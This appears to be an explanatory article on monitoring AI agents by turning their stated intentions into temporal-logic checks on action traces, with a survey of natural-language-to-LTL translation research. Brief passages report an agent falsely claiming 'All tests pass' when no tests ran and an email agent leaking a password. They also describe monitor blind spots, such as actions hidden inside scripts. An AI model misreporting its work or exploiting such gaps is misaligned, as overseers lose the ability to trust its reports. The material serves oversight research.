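# Turning an Agent's Stated Intentions into Checks on Its Behaviour

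## What does it mean to check an agent against its own words?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it open files, run commands or send messages, and that returns the results to it as new input. Agents often state what they are about to do. Checking an agent against its own words means turning such a statement into a condition precise enough for a program to test, then testing it against a record of what the agent did. Most of the tools come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science in which one program monitors another system as it runs and compares its behaviour with a specification. Unusually, the specification here comes from the agent itself, which writes it in ordinary English shortly before acting.

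Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent writes, "I'll run the tests before I commit, I won't touch the config files, and I'll keep the change small." (Tests are small programs that check whether the code still works, a commit saves a version of the code to the project's history, and config files hold settings.) The agent then edits a source file, runs the tests, edits the file again, and commits.

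The agent seems to have kept its promise about the config, since both edits went to a source file. Whether the edits were "small" depends on a threshold that somebody has to pick. The test promise is harder to judge than it looks, because the tests ran before the commit but on code that the agent later changed.

### The sentence, the trace, the predicate and the verdict

Every check of this kind has four parts. The sentence is the agent's statement of what it will or will not do. The trace is the time-ordered record of its actions. The predicate is a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false of a trace. A person or a translation program has to turn the sentence into the predicate. The verdict is the output, which can be satisfied, violated or, while the agent is still working, possibly undecided. The sentence in the example contains three promises, and it makes sense to give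 each its own predicate, because a single verdict on all three would not show which one was broken.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, built a check in which all four parts are easy to see. A language model writes a plan for a task, such as repairing software or navigating a website, then carries it out one action at a time. A rule-based program removes text that describes no action from the plan and matches each remaining step to the recorded actions, using rules written for that type of task. It counts the plan as kept only if every step it can score appears in the declared order, though other actions may come in between. The predicate is a fixed template, "these steps, in this order", which the agent's plan fills in. This check takes little computation and is easy to understand, but its template cannot express a promise to leave something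 alone.

A check can return "violated" because the agent acted against its stated intention, because the trace is missing an event, or because the predicate doesn't match the sentence's meaning.

### Traces, events and atomic propositions

*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of how agents err and recover, defines a trace as the time-ordered record of an agent's reasoning (where the system recorded any), its actions and the resulting observations. When checking an agent's words against its actions, it is better to leave out the reasoning, since that is more of the agent's words. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) leaves it out in its language for writing rules about agents, where a trace is a finite list of tool calls. Each call is an event with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position in the list. In the running example, the second event might have "shell" as its tool name, the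 command that starts the tests as its argument, "all passed" as its result, and 2 as its position.

An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about one moment of the trace, such as "a commit happens now". *Reelay* (Ulus, 2026), a software library for monitoring, builds these propositions from constraints on the fields of a single logged message, for example that one field is true, another exceeds 9.0 and a third equals "B". For the coding agent, "a config edit happens now" could mean that the tool is the file editor and the file's name is on a list that someone has drawn up. Linking a phrase like "the config files" to particular objects in the trace is called grounding, and a check is unreliable if its grounding is wrong.

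Once the propositions are defined, each moment of the trace reduces to the set of propositions true at that moment. The running example becomes {edit}, {test}, {edit}, {commit}.

That reduction discards information, and there is more than one way to do it. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives an example in which the choice determines whether a run passes the check. A rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires the resource and then delegates the work on it to a sub-agent. The log may place the parent's release before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes, and only one of these logs satisfies the rule, although the run is the same. The paper also describes an email agent that reads a message, leaks a password and sends a reply. A rule about reading and replying does not catch the leak, because it has no event for it. Similarly,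 if the coding agent commits by running a script that also rewrites a settings file, a trace that records only "commit" will show the config promise as kept.

### Linear temporal logic

Facts about single moments aren't enough to express that one thing happens before another. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for verifying computer programs, adds operators that relate one moment to others. The table has plain-language versions of the compact definitions in *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026), where A and B stand for any conditions.

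| Operator | Holds at a given moment if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always, G A | A holds now and at every later moment | At no point does the agent edit a config file |
| eventually, F A | A holds now or at some later moment | The agent commits sooner or later |
| next, X A | there is a next moment, and A holds there | The very next action is a test run |
| until, A U B | B holds now or later, and A holds at every moment before that | The agent only reads files until the developer approves, and approval does come |
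| weak until, A W B | A U B holds, or A holds from now on without end | The agent only reads files until the developer approves, and goes on only reading if approval never comes |
| once, P A | A holds now or held at some earlier moment | The tests have run at some point |
| since, A S B | B holds now or held earlier, and A has held at every moment after that, up to now | The agent has made no edit since a test run |

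Of these operators, only "next", "until" and "since" are basic. "Eventually A" is short for "true until A", "once A" for "true since A", and "always A" for "not eventually not A".

In everyday English, "until" usually corresponds to weak until, because someone who says "I'll only read files until you approve" does not promise that approval will come. *Tempus fugit* (2026), which describes a game for learning temporal logic, notes that the original form of LTL assumes infinite traces, while practical applications often work with finite ones. An agent's run is finite, so at its last moment every "next" condition is false, and "eventually commit" fails if no commit has happened by then.

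### Two readings of one promise

With these operators, "I'll run the tests before I commit" has at least two translations. On the earlier-test reading, whenever a commit happens, the tests ran at some earlier point:

G (commit → P test)

On the fresh-test reading, whenever a commit happens, the agent has made no edit since the last test run:

G (commit → (not edit S test))

The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then condition counts as true wherever its "if" part is false. Checking the trace moment by moment gives these results.

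| | 1: edit | 2: test | 3: edit | 4: commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P test | false | true | true | true |
| not edit S test | false | true | false | false |
| commit → P test | true | true | true | true |
| commit → (not edit S test) | true | true | true | **false** |

"Always" requires the condition to be true at every step of the trace. The earlier-test reading holds on this trace, but the fresh-test reading fails because its condition is false at the commit.

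The agent could have meant either. People who run tests before committing generally want to know that the code they commit works, which favours the fresh-test reading. But the tests did literally run before the commit, and if the last edit only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, few developers would say the agent had broken its promise. Neither reading requires the tests to pass, which may be what the developer cared about most.

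The design of existing tools settles the matter. The "Before" condition of Elkoussy and Perez compares the first occurrence of one tool call with the first occurrence of another. In the example, the first test run is at position 2 and the first commit at position 4, so the condition holds. This is close to the earlier-test reading, but the two differ when the agent never commits. "Before" is then false, while the LTL formula is true because it applies only if there is a commit. The ordered matching of Oota and colleagues would also accept the trace for a plan of "edit, test, commit", since it treats the second edit as a harmless extra. Barke and Murali list running tests before committing code among their "temporal guards", events that must come before a risky action. They treat the freshness of evidence as a separate question, using the example of a calendar agent that looks up someone's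 availability early in a conversation and books the meeting much later, when it should look again. The word "before" doesn't determine whether a test result goes stale in the way a calendar entry does, which is a judgement about software.

The same problem arises wherever people formalise English. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa et al., 2026) discusses the robot command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The avoidance may apply only to the trip to C or to the whole task. A robot that passes through A on its way to B satisfies the formula for the first reading but violates the formula for the second. This ambiguity is grammatical, so a parser can list the alternatives. The test promise has only one grammatical structure, and its two readings differ over what counts as having run the tests, so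 a parser would not detect the ambiguity.

More careful drafting helps but does not remove the problem. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program formalised each of 64 written haemodialysis requirements five times. For 12 of them, the formal versions disagreed in a way that pointed to ambiguity. One ambiguity came from a pair of thresholds for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, which left unclear which threshold applies at exactly 200. An agent's passing remark to a developer is likely to be looser than these safety requirements. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which covers aerospace requirements among others, found that missing information about timing was the most common cause of failed translations, and concluded that automated translation alone cannot fully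 resolve it. The intended meaning has to be settled by a project convention, the developer's decision, or a question to the agent before it starts.

### Intentions, instructions, predictions, reports and reasons

The formula for the test promise would also fit an instruction from the developer, "run the tests before you commit", or a later report from the agent, "I ran the tests before I committed". A program can check the same predicate in each case, but a violation means something different each time.

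Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, sorts utterances by their point. Directives, such as orders and requests, try to get the hearer to do something. Commissives, such as promises, commit the speaker to doing something. An instruction to the agent is a directive, and the agent's statement of intent is, roughly, a commissive. An agent that ignores an instruction it never said it would follow has disobeyed, but it has not gone back on anything it said. A good deal of work on agents checks whether they follow instructions. For instance, the rules of Elkoussy and Perez encode procedures that the experimenters chose.

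Reports belong to a third class, in which the speaker vouches that something is true. Searle illustrates how they differ from intentions with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "bacon" but the man has bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list by crossing out "bacon", but the shopper can't fix his mistake that way. A statement of intent is like the shopper's list. When it disagrees with the trace, the action is at fault, and rewriting the statement afterwards doesn't fix it. A final report is like the detective's list, and it is false if it doesn't match what happened, whatever the agent announced beforehand. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found a coding agent that falsely reported "All tests pass" when the log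 showed only file reads and text searches through the test files, and no test run.

Predictions are easy to confuse with intentions because both are about the future and often share the same grammar. An agent that says "The tests will probably fail the first time" hasn't committed to anything, and if the tests pass, it was merely mistaken. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) distinguishes the two by how the speaker could justify them, with evidence for a prediction and reasons for acting for an intention. Wording doesn't reliably show which is meant, because "I am going to" can introduce a prediction ("I'm going to run out of time") and "I am not going to" can introduce an intention.

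A trace can't confirm an agent's stated reason for what it does. Suppose the agent had written that it would leave the config files alone because the live system uses them. The trace can show that the files didn't change, but not that the agent left them alone for that reason.

The same limit applies to the intention itself. Anscombe notes that an expression of intention can be false because the speaker is lying or because the speaker fails to carry the intention out. Only the failure to carry it out shows up in a trace. If an agent says it will run the tests without meaning to, then runs them because a later message tells it to, the check still returns "satisfied". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to skip breakfast but skips it only because he forgets about it. His intention is fulfilled, though he did not act on it. Promises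 to leave something alone are especially likely to be kept this way. An agent fixing a bug unrelated to the settings will leave the config alone, as promised, without trying to.

Sorting utterances correctly is also a practical problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to extract planned steps from coding agents' prose, then checked a sample against the text by hand. Of 171 steps, 33 were not stated there. Typically the model had inferred an intention from the description of a fix, or had taken steps from a plan the agent was describing rather than proposing. A monitor that treated such steps as promises would record violations of promises the agent never made.

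### Why use the agent's own words?

Developers can also write rules and check those, but an agent's own statements fit the task at hand. A project's standing rules may require tests before every commit, but whoever writes them cannot foresee that a particular bug fix should leave the config files alone. Elkoussy and Perez could derive detailed rules for each of their benchmark tasks because a program had already generated a correct run for each one. Ordinary work has no such run to derive rules from, while the agent's announcement is available without extra work.

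The announcement also sets a standard before the agent acts, whereas the agent can fit a final report to whatever happened. A developer may rely on the announcement, for instance by not looking through the config files afterwards.

Finally, the trace is a record that the agent did not write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the agent writes both the plan and the final report, while the software around it logs each tool call as it happens. The trace is still not fully independent of the agent, which chooses the commands that are logged and may write the scripts they run. The agent also chooses what to promise, and if it says only "I'll be careful", a monitor has almost nothing to test. Important rules, such as never deleting the production database, should therefore come from the developer, whether or not the agent mentions them.

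## How does a sentence become a formal condition?

Semantic parsing is the conversion of ordinary sentences into logical formulas. For conditions about time, computer scientists developed much of the method using robots. A command such as "go to the living room but avoid the kitchen" gives a robot a goal and restricts how it may get there. The coding agent's announcement similarly includes a bug to fix and limits on how the agent will fix it.

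In *Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications*, Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues (2018) compare temporal logic with two other forms a sentence could be translated into. A list of movements is easy to execute but works only in the building it was written for. A description of the final state works in other buildings but can't easily express the order of events, as in "put down the knife before moving". A temporal formula can express the order without fixing the route. A robot passes the formula to a planner, a program that searches for movements that satisfy it, whereas a monitor checks whether movements that have already happened satisfy it. Both need the same translation, so the robot research carries over to monitoring, along with its weaknesses.

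### From hand-written rules to trained translators

The earliest systems avoided most of the difficulty by restricting the English that users could write. In the late 2000s Kress-Gazit and colleagues, whom Gopalan and colleagues credit with pioneering the field, had users write in "structured English", a small set of fixed sentence patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a formula, so a program can translate a sentence into LTL much as a compiler translates code. This takes no training examples, but someone has to design the patterns, users have to learn them, and the program can't translate a sentence that fits none of them.

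Having to use fixed sentence patterns is a nuisance for a person giving orders to a robot. It may matter less now, because a language model can easily follow an instruction to phrase its intentions that way. The drawback is that an agent completing patterns such as "I will not edit ___" may leave out a promise that fits none of them.

Dzifcak and colleagues (2009) accepted a different range of English by writing a combinatory categorial grammar for it. In this kind of grammar, each word's dictionary entry contains a category, which determines what the word can combine with, and a fragment of logic. When words combine, so do their fragments. An entry for "never", for instance, could supply "always not" and leave a gap for the action that follows. The output is a formula in CTL*, a relative of LTL that can also describe alternative futures. This system needed no example translations either,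 but Gopalan and colleagues object that people had to build the grammar by hand.

A grammar is also little help in deciding which of several pallets "the tire pallet" refers to. Tellex, Kollar and colleagues treated this as a question of probability in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (2011). Their program takes a command and a description of the surroundings, and builds a new probabilistic model whose structure follows the phrases of the command. It then looks for the combination of objects, places and movements that best fits all the phrases. The researchers trained it on crowdsourced commands paired with robot actions. The output is a plan for one command in one place, so the system solves the grounding problem but doesn't produce a condition that a monitor could test later.

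Gopalan and colleagues treated the whole problem as machine translation, with formulas as the foreign language. One neural network reads the command, and another writes the formula symbol by symbol. The probability of a formula y for a command x is a product with one factor per symbol:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step the program picks the most probable next symbol. Nobody has to write a grammar, but training requires many commands paired with their correct formulas.

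To collect examples, the researchers showed crowdworkers pictures of a robot's permitted and forbidden routes and asked them to write a one-sentence instruction. The workers preferred to describe what the robot should do. When the robot went to the green room and avoided the yellow one, they often named the rooms it should pass through without mentioning yellow, so the researchers had to relabel those examples by hand. Agents' statements could cause the same problem. "I'll only edit the parser" implies that the agent won't touch the config files, but a translator that looks for "won't" and "never" would miss that restriction.

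The researchers enlarged the collection by swapping colour words, so that "move to the red room" also yielded commands for the blue, green and yellow rooms. For the task of moving between rooms, this gave 3,382 commands but only 39 distinct formulas. The networks did well on new wordings of formulas in the training data and much worse on formulas absent from it.

This system translates sentences into geometric LTL, in which "always" covers only a random number of coming steps. This makes planning feasible, but a simulated robot told to put only non-red blocks in a bin began picking up red ones after about five to ten blocks had appeared. The limited "always" is therefore unsuitable for checking, and a monitor can keep the strict version because it does not plan.

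Some researchers tried to avoid laborious formula labels by training their parsers on sentences paired with examples of the robot's behaviour. Patel, Pavlick and Tellex did this in *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, as did Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020) in *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*. The approach that largely replaced these systems kept the labels but made each one useful in many more settings.

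### Lifting

Before translating a sentence, researchers can replace its specific phrases with placeholders, a step they call lifting. "Go to the bank, then the park" and "open the file, then the terminal" both become "do A, then B", so a translator can learn that temporal structure once for both. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) takes the term from *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021).

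One of Chen and colleagues' examples is a rule for office software: if a response appears in the chat program Slack, or a contact's entry changes in a marketing program, then a response must appear in the task manager Asana. After lifting, the rule becomes "if prop_1 or prop_2, then prop_3", and its translation is

G ((prop_1 or prop_2) → prop_3)

The same formula would fit a rule about traffic lights, so Chen and colleagues could pool training data from robot navigation and circuit design, and could also generate more. A program generated random formulas, the language model GPT-3 described them in English, and human annotators corrected the English where its meaning differed from the formula's. About 150 hours of human work produced 15,108 pairs of sentences and formulas, bringing the total to roughly 28,000.

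They then trained T5, a small language model, to translate skeletons. In use, GPT-3 finds the phrases and replaces them, T5 translates what remains, and a program puts the phrases back in a standard form. On three sets of test sentences, the combination was right about 95 percent of the time or more, while GPT-3 alone was right at most 59 percent of the time when translating whole sentences. GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models would do far better unaided. But with any model, splitting the job lets a developer inspect the skeleton and the list of phrases separately and see which is wrong.

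*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar system, Lang2LTL, for robots that navigate cities and buildings. Given a command and a database of landmarks, it produces a formula about those landmarks. The researchers collected 1,156 commands with formulas and expanded them to 49,655 by permuting the placeholders. Lang2LTL can work in a new city without retraining if it is given a map of that city.

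### One command through the pipeline

One example is the command "Go to the pharmacy, but never through the park, and visit the bank first." The landmark names in this table are invented.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the referring phrases | "the pharmacy", "the park", "the bank" |
| Replace them with placeholders | "Go to A, but never through B, and visit C first" |
| Translate the skeleton | F A and (not A U C) and G not B |
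| Ground the placeholders | A = elm_street_pharmacy, B = river_park, C = first_city_bank |
| Check that the formula is well formed | Every operator has the right number of arguments |

In Lang2LTL, a general-purpose language model (GPT-4) does the first step. Its prompt includes example commands with their phrases marked. It has to return each phrase whole, because "the store on Main Street" is one place even though the phrase contains the name of another. The system doesn't handle pronouns, so "go to the bank and wait outside it" would have to be rewritten first.

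The formula combines two of the templates behind Liu and colleagues' training data. "Ordered visit" supplies F A and (not A U C), which means the robot eventually goes to the pharmacy, but not before it has been to the bank. "Global avoidance" supplies G not B. The basic training set had only one template per command, so the researchers trained the translator further on 120,000 paired combinations before giving a robot commands of this kind. The robot correctly followed one such command to visit a kitchen counter, then a desk, and never a certain table.

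"First" is ambiguous, as "before" was in the test promise. Suppose the robot goes to the pharmacy, then the bank, then the pharmacy again. This trip violates the formula, because the robot reached the pharmacy before it had been to the bank. Liu and colleagues have another template, "sequence visit", which would give F (C and F A). This means the robot visits the bank at some point and the pharmacy at that point or later, so the same trip satisfies this second formula. Both formulas are legitimate LTL, and the choice between them depends on whether an early stop at the pharmacy does any harm.

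Grounding uses the map. Each landmark in the database has an identifier, a description (such as its street and type of business) and a function that returns true or false for any position of the robot. A language model converts the phrase and each description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. For a phrase with embedding r and a description with embedding z, the program computes

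similarity = (r · z) / (|r| |z|)

and picks the landmark with the highest value. The true-or-false function is what makes the result testable, since it turns "elm_street_pharmacy" from a name into an atomic proposition.

Lang2LTL grounds the phrases before it translates the skeleton. The translator receives only placeholders in either order, but grounding first means that two phrases for the same place get the same placeholder.

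If the map has two equally good matches, such as two branches of one coffee chain, Lang2LTL picks one at random. A robot fetching coffee may do fine with either, but a monitor that used the wrong branch would report a violation even if the robot did exactly what it was told. For checking, it is safer to define a phrase like "the pharmacy" as any pharmacy that fits the description, or to ask which one is meant.

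The last step concerns only the form of the formula. Lang2LTL writes formulas with the operator first, so the example becomes

& & F A U ! A C G ! B

where & means "and" and ! means "not". This notation needs no brackets, and a program can tell at every point what may come next. After "& & F A U ! A", for example, the "until" still lacks its second argument, so the formula cannot end there. Lang2LTL applies this test while the translator is writing and blocks any symbol that would break the grammar. Chen and colleagues instead check and repair the finished formula. Neither method would notice if the bank and the pharmacy had changed places, because the result would still be grammatical.

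A planner or solver can go further and check for contradictions. Liu and colleagues included 12 impossible commands, such as going to the counter but never visiting the counter, and the system stopped the robot each time. The same test would be useful for an agent that says, "I'll raise the timeout in settings.yaml, and I won't touch the config files." The contradiction appears only after grounding maps both phrases to the same file.

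### From landmarks to tool calls

A coding agent's landmarks are files, commands and the arguments of its tools. Its map would be the project's list of files together with the definitions of the tools it can call. The skeletons hardly change, but the placeholders do. In Lang2LTL a placeholder stands for a place, and the action is nearly always going there. An agent can read, edit, move or delete a file, and "the config files" alone doesn't determine which of these would break a promise. The placeholder has to cover the action as well, as it does in NL2TL:

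"I'll [run the tests] before I [commit], and I won't [touch the config files]."

With prop_1, prop_2 and prop_3 for the bracketed phrases, the earlier-test reading gives

(not prop_2 W prop_1) and G not prop_3

This is equivalent to the earlier formula with "once", which neither NL2TL nor Lang2LTL has among its operators. They also lack "since", so the fresh-test reading takes a longer route:

(not prop_2 W prop_1) and G (edit → (not prop_2 W prop_1))

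The condition is that the agent doesn't commit before the first test run, and after any edit it doesn't commit until it has tested again. In the running example, the agent violates this condition by committing after the second edit without testing again. The agent's sentence doesn't contain the word "edit", so a person or a language model has to add it.

The "won't" in "won't touch the config files" belongs outside the brackets. If the program had lifted the whole phrase, it would have to find an event of not touching something, and traces contain no such events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes this difficulty in a benchmark. In the benchmark's search-and-rescue part, "avoid" is an action the robot can perform, such as avoiding a gas leak, although translators commonly turn the word into "always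 not".

The benchmark is closer to tool calls than a city map is, because its propositions are actions with arguments. A translator has to turn "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" into deliver(bench, loading_dock), which has the form of a function call. English and colleagues found that existing systems lift and translate reliably but struggle to link propositions to the objects in a particular setting. Many earlier evaluations didn't measure this step, and others supplied the answer in advance. The translation tool nl2spec, for example, receives a dictionary from phrases to propositions as part of its input.

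Grounding can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) pairs the command "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" with the formula F (red_room and F green_room). Unless someone defines green_room to include the box, a robot that walks into the green room without it satisfies the formula. Similarly, if "run the tests" is grounded as any call to the test program, a call that only lists the available tests will count.

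An agent can also commit and then run the tests in a single shell command. If the trace records that command as one moment at which both propositions are true, the earlier-test formula holds, although the commit came first. A stricter condition that requires a test in an earlier command would reject this command, but it would also reject one that ran the tests first and then committed. Splitting compound commands into separate events before the check solves both problems.

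### Taking the vocabulary from the run

A translator needs to know which actions and arguments are available. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) gets this information by reading the run before compiling the rule. It is a monitor for agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. Its rules come from the skill's documentation, the operator or general policy rather than from the agent's announcements, but they are similar English sentences, such as a requirement to validate a file before using it.

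VIGIL first converts the recorded calls into uniform events, so that reading a file counts as the same action whether the agent uses a shell command or a special tool. To extract arguments from shell commands, it uses a catalogue of common commands and analyses the scripts that come with the skill. Without these arguments, the share of violations that VIGIL caught fell from about 96 to 64 percent.

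VIGIL collects every action, argument name and value that occurs in the events. A language model receives this vocabulary and the English rule, and drafts a formal version of the rule in a small policy language. VIGIL instructs the model to use only terms that appear in its input and not to judge whether the run broke the rule. An ordinary program then checks the draft against the vocabulary and reports a clause as unsupported if it cannot ground it there. The remaining clauses go to a solver, which decides whether the run complies.

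The policy language has ready-made forms for common conditions, including absence (this never happens) and precedence (this happens only after that). It also has variables, which plain LTL lacks. Take the promise "I'll back up each file before I edit it." With ordinary atomic propositions, this needs a separate formula for every file. In VIGIL's notation, slightly simplified, one line is enough:

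prec (edit with path = x, backup with source = x)

Every edit needs an earlier backup of the same file. Li and colleagues apply a rule of this form to software that processes dashcam video. The agent had validated the final output, but not the intermediate file that the rule covered. A check for "some earlier validation" could have accepted the run if the agent had validated another file early enough. The shared variable prevents this by requiring both actions to involve the same file.

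Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier policy languages for agents, which mostly tie their rules to a fixed set of actions or tasks. Reading the vocabulary from the run lets the same English rule apply to whatever tools and files turn up, but the rule can refer only to things in the recorded calls. In one run, the policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent started a script that wrote the archive and immediately deleted the original. Both steps took place inside the script, so the trace contained no write or deletion for the rule to refer to.

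Because of this restriction, the monitor may miss a broken promise to do something. Suppose the coding agent promises to run the tests before committing, then commits without ever running them. Under VIGIL's formal definitions, a condition on a term that the run doesn't contain is false, so there is no earlier test run and the commit is correctly a violation. But the compilation step sets aside clauses that it cannot ground. In a run without tests, "run the tests" may have nothing to refer to, so the monitor might not check the promise at all. A broader pattern, such as "a shell call whose command contains the name of the test program", avoids this problem because its action and argument occur in almost every coding run, whether or not the tests ran.

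A skill's documentation and an agent's promise both exist before the run, but VIGIL settles their formal meaning only once it has the agent's calls to read. The translation of a promise can therefore be shaped by what the agent did, even if the language model isn't told to be lenient. For example, if the only settings file the agent edited was a template, the translator has to decide whether templates are config files when it can already see that the answer determines the verdict. A developer can avoid this by grounding the main phrases before the agent starts, using the list of files and the definitions of the tools. The definition should also cover files that the agent creates during the run, for instance by counting anything in the settings folder as a config file.

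## How often is the translation wrong, and how are errors caught?

A wrong formula usually looks as plausible as a right one, and it distorts every verdict that follows. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models write wrong formulas. They used 306 sentences with reference formulas from Little Tricky Logic, a study of how people misunderstand LTL, and another 141 from textbooks. Each model received a sentence and a list matching each relevant phrase to a proposition, so it only had to translate the temporal structure. They counted a translation as correct if it held on exactly the same traces as the reference formula.

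The seven models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Gemini. Scores varied by model and prompt, from 15 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All seven models are more than a year old, and current ones probably do better. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly translated 38 to 59 percent of a small set of security requirements, again with the propositions supplied.

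For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than half of the recorded outputs failed superficially, because they were malformed or used propositions that weren't on the list. With a detailed prompt, a little over half of the formulas Claude wrote in usable form were right. Checking the grammar as the model writes, as Lang2LTL does, would prevent the malformed outputs but not the wrong formulas.

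The most common serious error was giving a temporal operator the wrong scope. Suppose an agent promises to test after every edit. The correct formula is G (edit → F test). If the brackets move, it becomes (G edit) → F test, which requires a test only if the agent does nothing but edit, so almost no run could violate it. Models also confused "always" (G) with "eventually" (F). For the promise not to edit config files, this gives F not config_edit, which is satisfied as soon as the agent does anything other than edit a config file.

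Conditions about the past, such as the fresh-test reading, were no harder to translate. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70 to 73 percent on 294 sentences rephrased with past-time wording, compared with 61 to 64 percent on the original task.

Danso and colleagues also recast the task as Python completion. The prompt contained a program with one class for each logical operator and a function that evaluates formulas on traces, and the model had to fill in the single line that defines the formula. The average score rose from 32 percent with the detailed prompt to 46 percent. The researchers call this a substantial improvement, but the two averages cover different models. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest, only on the Python version, and didn't test the GPT models on it. Of the two models tested on both, Claude gained 3 to 5 points and Gemini 1.5 Flash gained less than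 2.

### Scores with grounding included

Supplying the propositions removes the grounding problem from the test. English and colleagues argue that the accuracies above 90 percent in much of the literature depend on this kind of help, and their benchmark, VLTL-Bench, shows how much. When the sentences already had placeholders, the translator from NL2TL was 95 to 100 percent accurate on seven datasets. When English and colleagues combined it with the best available components for finding and grounding the phrases, the full system scored 60 percent for traffic lights, 54 percent for search and rescue, and 46 percent for a warehouse. Two other systems scored between 26 and 38 percent on the full task.

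The warehouse was hardest because its sentences describe objects indirectly. For example, "Look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" has to become search(wine_glass). The best model, GPT-4.1 mini, grounded only 34 percent of the warehouse phrases correctly. It was a small model even when the benchmark appeared, so the drop in accuracy from structure to the full task is more informative than the exact percentages. The near-perfect scores on structure may also overstate how well models translate what agents write, because all the benchmark's sentences come from 43 patterns and agents write more freely.

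Giving a model the full description of the setting did not reliably help. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's score in the warehouse from 24 to 34 percent of phrases, but lowered it for traffic lights from 67 to 28 percent. The longer description came with three worked examples instead of nine, which may explain part of the fall. A developer who gives the translator a list of project files therefore still has to check how it uses the list. The translator has much less grounding to do when the agent writes "settings.yaml" than when it writes "the config files".

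### When do two formulas mean the same?

The simplest way to score a translation is to compare it with the reference symbol by symbol, but this rejects correct formulas. The earlier-test reading can take either of these forms:

G (commit → P test)

not commit W test

Both formulas fail exactly when a commit has no test before it or at the same moment, although they share few symbols. Conversely, `F (C and F A)` and `(F C) and (F A)` look almost alike, but only the first requires C to come before A or at the same moment.

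To compare two formulas φ and ψ by meaning, a program searches for a trace that satisfies one and not the other:

(φ and not ψ) or (not φ and ψ)

A model checker can compare two formulas by searching systematically through possible behaviours for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. Any such trace is a concrete example of how the formulas differ, and if none exists, they are equivalent.

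A trace that satisfies the earlier-test reading (φ) but violates the fresh-test reading (ψ) must contain a test run, a later edit, and then a commit. With one event per moment, the shortest such trace is test, edit, commit, which is the running example without its first edit.

The other half of the search finds no trace that satisfies ψ and violates φ, because "no edit since a test run" already requires a test run. The fresh-test formula is therefore strictly stronger. If the agent meant the weaker promise, a monitor with the stronger formula will raise false alarms but miss no violations. If the agent meant the stronger promise, a monitor with the weaker formula will miss violations but raise no false alarms. It is therefore useful to record which half of the search succeeded, as Danso and colleagues did, and not just whether the formulas differ.

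Comparing the two formulas is only meaningful if they use the same propositions and the same convention about how traces end. For example, "always eventually A" (G F A) and "eventually always A" (F G A) differ on an endless trace. If A means "the light is on", a light that blinks forever satisfies only the first. On a finite trace, both formulas mean that A holds at the last moment. An agent's run is finite, so a model checker that assumes endless traces would report a difference that can never matter for the agent.

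Checking whether a translation is equivalent to a reference formula is also only as reliable as the reference. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) had experts list every reasonable formal version of some real safety requirements, and one requirement for a medical ventilator had 64 versions. Some translations counted as errors in benchmarks with a single reference formula may therefore be defensible readings.

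### Asking a person about example traces

An agent's promise comes without any reference formula. But the search for a separating trace works just as well on two candidate translations, and a person can then say whether the behaviour in the trace would be acceptable. This is usually easier than reading the formulas. Suppose a translator proposes four conditions for the test promise:

| Every commit needs an earlier … | Tests pass, edit, commit | Edit, tests fail, commit |
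|---|---|---|
| test run | allowed | forbidden by none of its terms, so allowed |
| passing test run | allowed | forbidden |
| test run with no edit since | forbidden | allowed |
| passing test run with no edit since | forbidden | forbidden |

If the developer rejects the first trace, only the last two conditions remain, and their answer on the second trace decides between them. Two traces are enough for four conditions because each answer rules out half of those left.

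ARTEMIS, the tool that Mendoza and colleagues built, looks for such even splits. It counts how many candidates allow each possible trace and how many forbid it, then picks a trace that makes the smaller count as large as possible. With n candidates, this usually takes about log₂ n questions. But even splits don't always exist. If no two candidates allow the same trace, an answer may remove only one of them.

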